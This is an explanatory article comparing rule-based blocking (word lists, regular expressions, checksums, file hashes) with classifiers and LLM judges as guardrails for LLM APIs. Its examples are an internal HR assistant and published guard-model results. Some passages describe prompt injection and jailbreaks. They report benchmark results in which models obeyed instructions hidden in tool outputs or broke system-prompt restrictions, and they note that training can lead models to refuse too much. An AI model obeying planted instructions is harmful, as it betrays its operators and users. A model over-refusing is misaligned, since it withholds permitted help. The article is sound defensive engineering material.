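# Rule-based blocking of harmful requests and confidential documents in LLM APIs, compared with model-based filtering

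## Where a request to a language model can be stopped

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most companies that use one rent access from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon, and their software sends text to the provider through a programming interface (API). A company that offers such software to employees or customers usually has to block some of what passes through it, including requests for help with something harmful and requests for information the user has no right to see.

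Programmers can block text with fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden words or a check of the user's permissions. They can also have a trained model estimate what the text means, and block it if the model rates it as harmful enough. Both methods are guardrails, which are checks outside the main model that can block, mask or change a request or an answer.

For example, a company might have an internal assistant that can search its files and answer questions about them. One file is a plan for layoffs, which Ana, who works in HR, is allowed to read but Ben, an engineer, is not. Ben also asks the assistant ordinary questions, such as how to kill a process (stop a running program) in Python.

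### The path of one request

Ben types, "Which teams lose people in the spring?" He has logged in, so the company's server has his name and the groups he belongs to. The server builds a request for the provider and attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the company as the paying customer. Ana's requests carry the same key.

Providers offer a field for identifying the end user, but it carries little information about that person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, a "safety identifier", a stable string that the application makes by hashing (irreversibly scrambling) the username or email address. Anthropic's Ruby client has a similar field, and Anthropic asks developers to keep names, email addresses and phone numbers out of it. Both fields are meant to help catch abuse. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, from GPT-5 onwards OpenAI's classifiers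 sort requests by risk, and in a clear case OpenAI can block one identifier without blocking the rest of the organisation. A provider can use a hash to tell that the same person keeps asking about pathogens, but not whether that person works in HR.

Ansari (2026) surveyed four large providers in *Beyond Training* and found that all of them authenticate accounts in production, but each account belongs to the API customer. If a company wants a later check to depend on a particular user, such as Ben, its own software has to pass along that user's identity. For example, Microsoft requires a token carrying the user's identity before the data security policies in Purview, its data governance product, can apply to that user's interactions.

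The server now combines Ben's question with a system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model. This is the first place where a guardrail can act, by checking Ben's words, and perhaps the rest of the prompt, before the model receives them. AWS, in *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, describes tags that developers can use to limit the check to the user's text, leaving out system instructions, search results and earlier conversation. Microsoft also reports that its filters work better when the prompt's format separates system, user and assistant text.

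To answer Ben, the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches the company's document store for passages relevant to his question and gives them to the model along with the question. A second check can act on these passages before they enter the prompt. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* calls such checks "retrieval rails" and lists document filtering among their uses. The check can use each document's identity, the record of who may read it and, if the server supplies it, Ben's account. Once the plan is in the prompt, it is ordinary text, and later checks won't have its permission record unless the application passes it along separately.

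The model then writes an answer, and an output check can examine it. In Amazon's service, according to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail first evaluates the input against every configured policy in parallel. If any policy triggers, the user gets a preset message and AWS discards the model's work. Otherwise the guardrail evaluates the response and either passes it on unchanged, replaces it with the preset message or masks the sensitive parts. An output check can catch what an input check cannot, because a harmless question can lead the model to reproduce a paragraph of the layoffs plan. But the output check often has no indication of which file the paragraph came from.

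The timing of a check also matters, because many assistants stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them. Redpanda's gateway, which sits between applications and model providers, holds back each batch of streamed text until the guardrail allows it. If a later batch fails, the stream ends, but the earlier batches have already reached the user. If the answer named Ben's team in its second sentence and the check only triggered on the fourth, Ben would already have read the team's name.

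The last place to act is the tool call. In many newer systems the model works as an agent: it proposes actions, such as sending an email or querying a database, and the surrounding software carries them out. A check before the action has the tool's name and its arguments, and a check afterwards has the result before it goes back to the model. Microsoft, in presenting its Agent Control Specification, gives the example of an email agent that must not write to outsiders. The check reads the recipient's address and denies the call if the address is external. It never has to interpret the message. (Document search is itself often a tool call, in which case the permission check on the plan belongs here.)

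Tool checks are newer than the others and easier to leave out by accident. In Microsoft's Foundry service, they are still in preview. Microsoft warns that a guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on the underlying model. If an administrator sets a violence filter for the agent's input and output but not for its tools, the service doesn't scan tool calls or their results for violence.

### Rules, classifiers and LLM judges

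*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It sorts the guardrails by technique into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based, and this division also works well outside jailbreaks.

A rule is a condition that people write and ordinary code checks, and it always gives the same verdict for the same inputs. Two examples are "block any message containing the word *kill*" and "return this file only to members of the HR group". The first takes a text as its input, while the second takes a user and a permission record. Wang and colleagues write about jailbreaks, so their rule-based category covers only rules that take text as input.

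A classifier is a model trained on examples to score a text for each category of harm, such as violence or hate. A threshold turns the score into a verdict. An LLM judge is a language model that is given a written policy and a text, and asked whether the text breaks the policy. According to the survey, rules are cheap to run and easy to inspect but fail on attacks that match no known pattern. Classifiers handle new attacks better but need training data and computing power. LLM judges can explain their verdicts but cost the most to run.

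Commercial products combine rules and models. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails includes exact-match word filters and patterns that customers write themselves, along with content filters of adjustable strength and a probabilistic detector for personal data. These may look alike on a settings page, but they change differently over time. A custom word list changes only when somebody edits it, while AWS updates the underlying models automatically and advises customers to keep testing their guardrails. A message that passed in March may therefore fail in June even though the customer changed nothing.

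### Refusals and system prompts

A model can also refuse a request without a guardrail, because its developer trained it to. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But the provider, which decides what the model refuses, doesn't know that the layoffs plan exists.

So the company might try writing "Do not discuss the layoffs plan with anyone outside HR" in the system prompt. Like a rule, this instruction was written by people and has a clear meaning, but no code checks it. The model receives it as text, together with Ben's question and whatever the search returned, and may or may not follow it.

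Developers train models to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI ranks system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, then any in the output of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, say it is hard to train models to follow such a ranking robustly, partly because conflicts between instructions can be subtle and partly because models learn shortcuts such as refusing too much.

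*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well models keep to restrictions in a system prompt. The researchers gave 32 model configurations a system prompt containing a restriction, then had the user ask for something that would break it. In one test the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". On average the models kept to the system prompt in 84.6% of these conflicts, and in 82.0% where the restriction concerned disclosing information. Overall scores varied widely, with GPT 5.4 at 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B at 60.4%. The researchers also hid conflicting instructions in the output of tools, such as an email the model had to summarise. On average the models resisted 69.6% of these instructions, although Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them.

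For direct requests, adding clauses to the system prompt that told the model to ignore attempts to override it raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. A company that relies on its system prompt to control tone or topic should include such clauses, and with a strong model the result may be good enough.

Even at 98.3%, it isn't good enough for the layoffs plan, because Ben can rephrase and try again, and he needs to succeed only once. The benchmark used fixed, single-turn requests, so a person who adapts to each refusal would probably succeed more often than its figures suggest.

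*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) argues that the problem lies in how LLMs process text, not only in how they are trained. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly apart. An LLM has no such separation to enforce: "there is only ever 'next token'". David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should put deterministic safeguards around what the system can do.

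In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the security organisation OWASP tells developers not to use the system prompt as a security control, and not to delegate authorization to the LLM, whether through the system prompt or otherwise. OWASP has since replaced its 2025 list of LLM risks with a 2026 edition. SC Media reports that prompt injection is still the top risk in the new list and disclosure of sensitive information is second.

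### Two different questions

A company may want to know whether a text is harmful, or whether a particular user is allowed to read a document. These are quite different questions, and the kind of check the company needs depends on which one it is asking.

Whether a request is harmful depends mostly on its words and their context. For example, "How do I kill a process in Python?" is harmless no matter who sends it, so permission records don't help to classify it. A rule that blocks the word "kill" would wrongly reject the question, but a filter that estimates meaning has a good chance of allowing it.

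The second is a question about authority. Suppose Ana and Ben both type "Summarise the layoffs plan", but only one of them is allowed to see the plan. A check that takes only the text as input has to treat both requests the same way. A better classifier doesn't help, because the text doesn't show who is asking or what the HR department decided about the file.

The distinction between the two is not always clear. Harm can depend on who is asking. OpenAI, for example, runs a special access programme for life science organisations that need less restricted answers. Authority can depend on more than the user and the file. Microsoft describes an access token that is fine for posting a meeting summary to the chat service Slack but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a document marked confidential. And if somebody pastes half the layoffs plan into meeting notes that all engineers can open,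 Ben will have permission to read them. Noticing the problem takes some judgement about what the notes contain.

### Counting the errors

A check can fail by missing content it should block or by blocking acceptable content. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company's harm filter handles 10,000 requests in a week and should block 100 of them.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
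| Should be blocked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of requests that should have been blocked but got through, which is 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable requests that the filter blocked, which is 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that should have been blocked, which is 80 of 278, or about 29%.

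About seven in ten blocks here hit acceptable requests like Ben's Python question, even with a false positive rate of only 2%, because acceptable requests outnumber the others by 99 to 1. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests had deserved blocking, a filter with the same error rates would have blocked 800 of them and 180 acceptable ones, for a precision of 82%. Precision measured on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in an office where attacks are rare.

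Wang and colleagues call the miss rate for jailbreak attempts the "pass guardrail rate". They distinguish it from the attack success rate, which counts only attacks that get past the guardrail and also draw a harmful answer from the model. The attack success rate therefore depends partly on the model's own refusals, so it can make a weak guardrail look strong.

Misses and false positives can be counted for documents too. A miss means that Ben receives a passage from the layoffs plan, and a false positive means that Ana asks for it and gets nothing. Twenty misses a week might be tolerable in a filter for rude jokes, but one miss on the layoffs plan is enough for it to reach the whole engineering department within hours.

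## Word lists, patterns and other rules that read text

A blocklist takes less computation than any other check the company can run on Ben's messages. It is a list of words, phrases or patterns that trigger a rule when they appear.

### From text to verdict

The program first normalises the text, removing differences that shouldn't affect the result. It usually converts everything to lower case, so that "KILL" and "kill" match the same entry, reduces runs of spaces to a single space, and replaces variant encodings of a character with one standard form. Microsoft's *Text moderation concepts* describes an older service that can correct spelling before it looks for listed terms, changing "lazzy" to "lazy". In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), which compared ways for people to build their own filters, the rule-writing tool also caught repeated letters, such as "coooool"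 for "cool". Corrections like these can introduce errors, for example by turning an unusual surname into a listed word.

Next, the program looks for matches. An entry can be an exact word or phrase, or it can be a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of character strings. Discord, a chat service whose moderators can write such patterns, describes a regular expression as "like a bunch of keywords all packed into one". Suppose HR stamps a reference such as HR-2026-014 on every page of its confidential files. The expression `HR-\d{4}-\d{3}` matches all ten million possible references in this format, because `\d` stands for any digit and the number in braces is the number of digits.

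An expression for sixteen digits, with or without spaces between them, finds most payment card numbers. Unfortunately it also finds order numbers and tracking numbers of the same length. A third step can remove most of these. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the issuer chooses so that a certain sum comes out as a multiple of ten. To test a number with this method, the Luhn algorithm, the program starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. Here is the calculation for 4012 8888 8888 1881, a dummy number that developers use to test payment systems:

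| Digit | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The sum is 90, so the number passes. With a final 2 instead of 1, the sum would be 91 and the number would fail. On average, one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes. If the company's messages contain 1,000 random order numbers in a week, the pattern flags all of them, but only about 100 also pass the checksum.

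When a text matches, the program can block it, mask the matching part or only log the match. Masking is useful when the rest of the message is fine. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information), Bedrock can replace an email address with the label {EMAIL} and let the rest of a call summary through. Logging lets the company see what a new rule would have blocked.

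### Files, lengths and rates

The filter can also match whole files. It runs each file through a hash function, which turns any input into a short, fixed-length string, and looks up the result in a list of hashes of known files. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, identical files always produce the same hash and different files practically never do. If Ben uploads an exact copy of the layoffs plan, the filter can recognise it without storing the plan itself.

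Changing one comma in a file changes its hash completely, and a single paragraph from the plan has a different hash from the file. A list of file hashes is therefore of little use for checking the assistant's answers, which contain passages rather than files. Platforms that search for known abuse images use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when somebody resizes or compresses the image. But someone has to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, and the system can wrongly match two different images.

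Limits on length and rate are also rules, but the program measures or counts instead of matching. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* accepts at most 10,000 characters per call. An application has to reject or split longer texts, and a careless split can cut a listed phrase in half. Providers also limit traffic. In February 2025, AWS doubled the rate at which customers in two US regions could call its stand-alone guardrail check, to 50 calls per second (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits*, 2025).

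Quotas like these protect the provider's capacity. The company can add its own limit, such as twenty messages a minute for each user, which would slow down anyone trying one phrasing after another. Whether a message passes then depends on how many the user has sent recently as well as on its text, so the same text may pass at 10:00 and be blocked at 10:01.

### What Azure and Bedrock offer

Microsoft and AWS both offer text rules to supplement their model-based filters, such as Azure's severity levels and Bedrock's denied topics. Microsoft considers its configurable filters sufficient for most needs and recommends blocklists for terms specific to one customer. In *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, AWS suggests word filters for profanity and the names of competitors or products.

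| Service | What it matches | Documented limits | On a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure OpenAI blocklists | Exact terms or regular expressions | 10,000 terms per list, 1,000 characters per term | Rejects the prompt or cuts off the answer |
| Azure AI Content Safety blocklists | Custom terms | 10,000 terms across all lists, 128 characters per term | Reports the match to the application |
| Bedrock word filters | Exact words and phrases | 10,000 custom items, three words per item | Blocks or only reports |
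| Bedrock custom patterns | Regular expressions | 500 characters per pattern, no lookaround | Blocks, masks or only reports |

Customers attach the first kind of list to a model they run in Azure, while Content Safety is a separate service that an application can call with any text. Content Safety customers can choose whether a blocklist match ends the analysis at once or the classifiers still run. In both services, a new term can take about five minutes to take effect. The lists attached to models are still in preview in Microsoft's Foundry portal and, according to Microsoft, support only Azure OpenAI models, so a company that runs another developer's model there needs to do its matching elsewhere.

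Developers also have to handle matches in prompts and answers differently. If Ben's prompt contains a listed term, Azure returns an error (status 400). If the model's answer contains one, Azure cuts the answer off at the match but still returns a success status (200), with a note that the content filter ended it. An application that checks only for errors could therefore show Ben a truncated answer without an explanation.

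Bedrock's regular expressions don't support lookaround, which sets conditions on the text before or after a match. A customer who wants to match nine digits unless "order no." comes just before them has to put that exception in its own code. The Luhn checksum also belongs in that code, because a regular expression that computed it would be enormous.

Bedrock's ready-made setting for card numbers is part of its probabilistic detector for personal data. Because that detector depends on context, AWS advises customers not to submit single words or short phrases. Unlike a checksum, the detector can recognise a card number from its last four digits, but customers cannot work out its results by hand.

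Bedrock's profanity filter is a list, but unlike a custom list it changes without any action by the customer, because AWS keeps updating it.

### Hard cases

Suppose the company puts "kill" on its list to stop threats, and the rule blocks Ben's Python question. Somebody adds an exception for messages containing "process", but the rule then blocks a designer's request to kill the background music in a video. The exception also lets through real threats that contain the word "process".

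The rule may also match inside other words. "Skill" contains "kill", so a search for "kill" would block "Which skills does this job need?" The expression `\bkill\b` prevents this, since `\b` matches only at the edge of a word. But it doesn't match "killed" or "killing", so the company has to add those separately. A developer should test how a provider's "exact match" treats longer words before relying on it.

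A word list can also block people who quote a listed word for a legitimate reason. When an employee complains that a colleague used a slur and Ana, an HR officer, asks the assistant to summarise the complaint, the rule blocks her request because the slur is on the list. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) gives a similar example from the discussion site Reddit. In 2016 many people wanted to discuss Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women, and a word rule flags such posts because of the language they quote.

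A harmful request can also consist entirely of ordinary words. Microsoft's instructions for Content Safety use "bleed" and "blood" as sample terms, which catch the test sentence "I want to beat you till you bleed". The same list would block "Where can I give blood?". Users can get past a word list by rewording a request. For example, "Write him a note that makes him too scared to come to work" contains neither term and would pass.

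Rules written for one language can miss harmful text in another and block harmless text. Microsoft's prebuilt profanity list is in English, so a company with a Berlin office needs a second list for German insults. If the English list contains "die", it will block most German messages, because *die* is one of the German words for "the". Chinese is written without spaces between words, so `\b` can't be used to match whole words in it.

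A text rule is reliable when everything it should block contains a fixed pattern that almost nothing acceptable contains. Otherwise, it will miss some forbidden content or block ordinary messages. Full card numbers (especially when the rule also verifies the checksum), exact copies of known files, and secret keys that start with a known prefix come close to meeting both conditions, while threats meet neither.

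HR's reference numbers also have a fixed form, so a rule can reliably keep "HR-2026-014" out of the assistant's answers. The contents of the layoffs plan have no fixed form, so if the model summarises the plan without the reference, the rule has nothing to match. If the reference appears, the rule blocks the answer for Ana as well as Ben, unless the company's code also checks the user's account.

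### The names ChatGPT would not write

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" appeared. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The error occurred wherever the name was in the prompt. It also occurred when the prompt didn't contain the name but led the model to write it, so a check was probably running on the answers too. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that "David Mayer" worked again by the following Tuesday, but the professors' names and three others still triggered the error.

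Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, pointed out that the problem affected the ChatGPT apps but not OpenAI's API. This is strong evidence that the block was in the software around the model. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake.

Several of the other people had complained about the chatbot. Turley had written that it invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI out of court over false statements. According to ZME Science, Guido Scorza had asked for his data to be removed under European privacy law. A list of names added one by one after complaints would explain most of this, but OpenAI didn't confirm that it kept one.

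If the aim was to stop ChatGPT from repeating a false story about Turley, blocking his name was effective and far quicker than retraining a model. But name blocking also ended the conversation for a student asking about Zittrain's work on internet governance, and for anyone asking about a different person with a listed name. A word list can match a name more easily than a false statement about the person, which can be worded in many ways.

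### China's keyword library

China has put keyword lists into a national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). An appendix on assessing services describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider updates at least once a week. The library covers 17 risks. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, such as incitement to subvert state power and the promotion of violence or pornography, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, and each needs at least 100.

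These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so the provider can choose where to put the other 7,500. A Bedrock word filter holds at most 10,000, so a library of the minimum size would fill it and leave no room for the next week's additions.

The appendix is labeled "for reference". The standard builds on a February 2024 document, also translated by CSET, that included the keyword library in its main text, under "Other Requirements". The new standard's main text still requires providers to check user input with "keywords, classification models, and other means", and to suspend service to users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. If a model runs on the user's device, the provider must review its output with keyword libraries or similar technology and update the libraries regularly when the device is online. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese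 AI companies compete so fiercely.

The standard also limits refusals. In its tests, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The latter include questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history, gender and health, many of which will contain a sensitive keyword. If blocked questions count as refusals, a provider that blocked every keyword match would probably exceed the 5% limit, so it needs another way to decide which matches to block.

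### The cost of upkeep

A weekly update means somebody has to keep finding new terms and removing bad ones. Reddit's volunteer moderators have done this work for more than ten years. One of them, Chad Birch, wrote the tool AutoModerator in 2013, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. Moderators write rules that look for words and regular expressions in a post's title or text, or that check properties such as its length and the age of the author's account. They also choose the action that follows a match. According to *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022), AutoModerator removed about 103.6 million posts and comments in 2021, or 58.9% of everything moderators removed.

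The researchers write that moderators of small communities like such rules because they can adapt them to local norms, predict what the rules will do and explain a mistake to the person affected. But the five moderators they then interviewed about maintaining their rules couldn't estimate what a new rule would do before it went live, and two of them used fake accounts to submit test posts. Wrongly removed posts were hard to find because the author had to complain or a moderator had to search the log. When moderators found an error, they struggled to work out how to narrow the rule. Two also had trouble telling which part of a post had triggered which rule, and one said of some removed comments, "I can't figure out what's the word."

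Five people are a small sample, but these problems would arise with any long list, because a few hundred rules are hard to understand together even if each one is simple. Song and colleagues built a tool that runs a draft rule on a community's existing posts and highlights likely errors, and the ten moderators who tried it wrote more precise rules. A company could do something similar by setting a new Bedrock word filter to report matches without blocking them, then reading a week of results before turning on blocking.

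For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied Reddit's AutoModerator by working as moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 others. Jhaver told MIT Technology Review that wrongful removals frustrate users, who must then ask a moderator to restore the post. Moderators therefore spend part of the time a rule saves them on handling appeals.

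A rule takes more work to write when it has to list the many words people might use. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reproduces several rules from a newer Reddit feature that checks a post before its author submits it. One uses a single short regular expression to block posts with web addresses in their titles. Another discourages requests for technical support and needs 54 words and phrases, including "Help", "Problem", "How to", "Lag" and "Lagging". This list would match a great many harmless titles, so it is sensible that the rule only shows the author a message and doesn't block the post.

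Regular expressions shorten such lists, but not everyone can write them. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* left them out of its rule-writing tool because they might be too difficult for ordinary users. The tool allowed at most two conditions for including a text and one for excluding it.

Reddit now wants language models to do much of this work. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that moderators will write rules in plain language and a model will judge whether a post breaks them. Reddit announced in August 2026 that this system and two newer tools would eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement, after tests in more than 700 communities. According to Android Authority (2026), the company also said it wasn't ready to replace the existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

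## Classifiers and LLM judges that estimate meaning

Some harmful requests use only ordinary words, such as "Write him a note that makes him too scared to come to work", so a filter has to estimate their meaning to catch them. Developers can train a classifier on thousands of labelled messages, or describe a threat in plain language and have a language model check each message against that description.

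### From labelled examples to a score

A developer who trains a classifier starts with a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm the classifier should recognise. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the whole process in *ExpGuard*, where the taxonomy has 13 categories, including violence, privacy violation, fraud and unqualified professional advice. Their classifier is aimed at finance, medicine and law, which they chose because these fields are widespread and the stakes are high. Specialist jargon can also hide harm from a general filter, as in one of their examples, "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". A haircut is a cut in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the request is for help in making assets look safer than they are.

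To build the set of examples, the researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them, and added prompts from public datasets. Three other language models then assigned each example to a category, and the researchers kept those on which at least two models agreed. All three agreed on just 64% of the specialist examples. For instance, one model labelled a text explaining how to profit from delays between currency markets as fraud, while the other two labelled it harmless.

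The resulting dataset had 58,928 labelled prompts, with 2,275 examples set aside for testing. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to match the labels. Training took about three hours on four GPUs, so most of the work was in making the examples.

A trained classifier gives each text *x* a score *s(x)*, usually between 0 and 1. The application blocks the text if *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is a threshold. Some classifiers give a score for each category, while ExpGuard gives a single verdict of safe or unsafe.

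A classifier can use the numbers that the main model already computes while processing a prompt, instead of running a separate model. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) averaged these numbers over harmful examples and over safe ones, then checked which average a new prompt was closer to. The check added less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process the prompt, and the best version was slightly more accurate than the best separate guard model they tested. But a company that uses a model through an API normally can't see these numbers, so its provider would have to run the check.

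### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a classifier for threats gives these invented scores to six messages:

| Message | Right verdict | *s(x)* | *t* = 0.4 | *t* = 0.6 | *t* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Tell him I'll break his arm on Friday" | Block | 0.93 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Summarise this complaint: he said he would kill me" | Allow | 0.71 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
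| "Write him a note that makes him too scared to come to work" | Block | 0.66 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| "Kill the background music in the video" | Allow | 0.45 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Remind her that I know where her children go to school" | Block | 0.41 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| "How do I kill a process in Python?" | Allow | 0.06 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Misses** | | | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
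| **False positives** | | | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Raising the threshold removes false positives and adds misses. No threshold gets all six messages right, because the complaint has a higher score than two of the threats. The company needs a classifier that scores every threat above the complaint. Plotting recall (one minus the miss rate) against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives a trade-off curve, usually called the ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves the filter along its curve, and a better classifier has a higher curve.

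Developers can also train a model to be more cautious. The guard model Aegis-Guard has a Defensive version, which treats borderline texts labelled "needs caution" as unsafe, and a Permissive version, which treats them as safe. When Choi and colleagues ran both on their specialist prompts, the Defensive version blocked 6.7% of the acceptable prompts and missed 21.9% of the harmful ones, while the Permissive version blocked 1.3% and missed 47.5%.

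To compare classifiers fairly, researchers can fix one error and measure the other. Choi and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it blocked 1% of acceptable texts, then measured how many of the harmful texts it caught:

| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Finance prompts | Medical prompts | Legal prompts | All prompts | All answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExpGuard | 86.5% | 83.7% | 88.5% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
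| WildGuard | 66.8% | 59.3% | 74.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.3% | 21.4% | 36.9% | 35.5% | 48.1% |

If a company accepts false positives on 5% of prompts instead, ExpGuard catches 91.3% of harmful prompts and WildGuard 78.2%.

ExpGuard had an advantage in this test because the researchers produced its training examples and the test prompts in much the same way. Co-authors who work in banking checked the financial labels, but no experts checked the others. On public test sets with more general prompts, ExpGuard's average recall at the same 1% rate was 58.1%, still ahead of Llama Guard 3 (48.2%) and WildGuard (44.6%). On the answers in the public sets, Llama Guard 3 did slightly better than ExpGuard.

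The researchers could find the 1% threshold because they already had the right label for every text. A company that installs a classifier at its ordinary setting may get a very different rate. At that setting, WildGuard wrongly blocked 1.2% of acceptable prompts in one public test set and 41.2% in another. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), an announcement from a company that makes moderation models, explains that every platform has different data, so no calibration works everywhere. (A score is well calibrated if about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 are harmful.) A company installing a classifier therefore needs to label a few hundred of its own messages before it chooses *t*, and more if harmful ones are rare.

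### Severity levels and denied topics

Cloud providers often let administrators choose a blocking threshold from preset levels. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters for models in Azure AI Foundry* describes classification models that rate text as safe, low, medium or high for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. By default, Azure blocks prompts and answers rated medium or high. An administrator can change which levels Azure blocks for each kind of harm, much as they would edit a word list, but a model still assigns each message its level.

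A classifier's categories also limit what it can catch. When Choi and colleagues tested three systems on their specialist prompts, ExpGuard had an F1 score of 0.93, Azure's filter only 0.14, and OpenAI's moderation service below 0.01. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. The invented harm filter in the first section, with 29% precision and 80% recall, has an F1 of about 0.42. The two low scores are partly due to scope, because hiding a haircut in a valuation isn't violence, hate, sexual content or self-harm. A bank that turned on Azure's filter at its strictest setting would still have little protection against requests for help with fraud.

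Amazon's content filters work in a similar way, with an adjustable strength for each category. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists the categories as hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Customers can also define "denied topics". A bank might deny topics related to illegal investment advice. A topic has no fixed list of words, so a model has to estimate whether a text is about it. If the company made layoffs a denied topic, the filter would block questions about the plan from both Ana and Ben, though it would probably miss some of Ben's.

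### Judges that read a written policy

A trained classifier keeps the definitions it learned from its training examples. If the company decides that employees may quote threats to report them, someone has to relabel examples and retrain the model, whereas with an LLM judge they can add a sentence to the policy.

*LPG* (2026) defines the task for guardrails of this kind. The judge receives a text *x* and a policy with numbered items *p*₁ to *p*ₖ. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, the numbers of the items it violates. In the paper's proposed method, the model first works out what the user is really asking for, then picks out the relevant policy items and assesses each one. If item 2 forbids threats, the judge might return "unsafe, policy 2" for the request for a frightening note, so a person handling Ben's appeal would at least know which item to reread.

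Several developers have released open-weight models for this job that a company can download and run on its own machines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety*, these models apply a policy written by the developer using them and explain their reasoning. But Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, say that models that generate text take seconds per check, so live chat services have long relied on classifiers with fixed categories.

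Newer models skip the explanation. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a model with three billion parameters, released in August. The operator writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and can add a definition of what counts as unsafe. The model then computes a number *a* for the answer "yes" and a number *b* for "no", and the software turns them into a score:

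*s(x)* = *eᵃ* / (*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*)

If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.4, the score is 0.69, which the company can compare with a threshold like any classifier's score. To teach Shieldstral to follow a policy closely, Mistral wrote pairs of similar policies and had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that they broke one policy but not the other. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, Mistral doesn't offer the model through its own API, so companies have to host it themselves.

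Two more models of this type, which their makers call decision models, appeared in October 2026. Musubi's PolicyLM has 1.7 billion parameters and scores a text for several categories at once. Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1, released later that month, also answers several policy questions in one pass, so a single run can check for threats, hate and self-harm.

Asking a model several questions in one prompt can make its answers worse. Zentropi warns that the model's answer to one question can influence its answer to the next. The company says it trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent, but still suggests repeating any question answered with low confidence in a separate prompt before taking a sensitive action. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with ShieldGemma, Google's guard model. When several safety rules were combined in one prompt,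 some of its scores fell almost to zero and none rose above 0.3, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked nothing.

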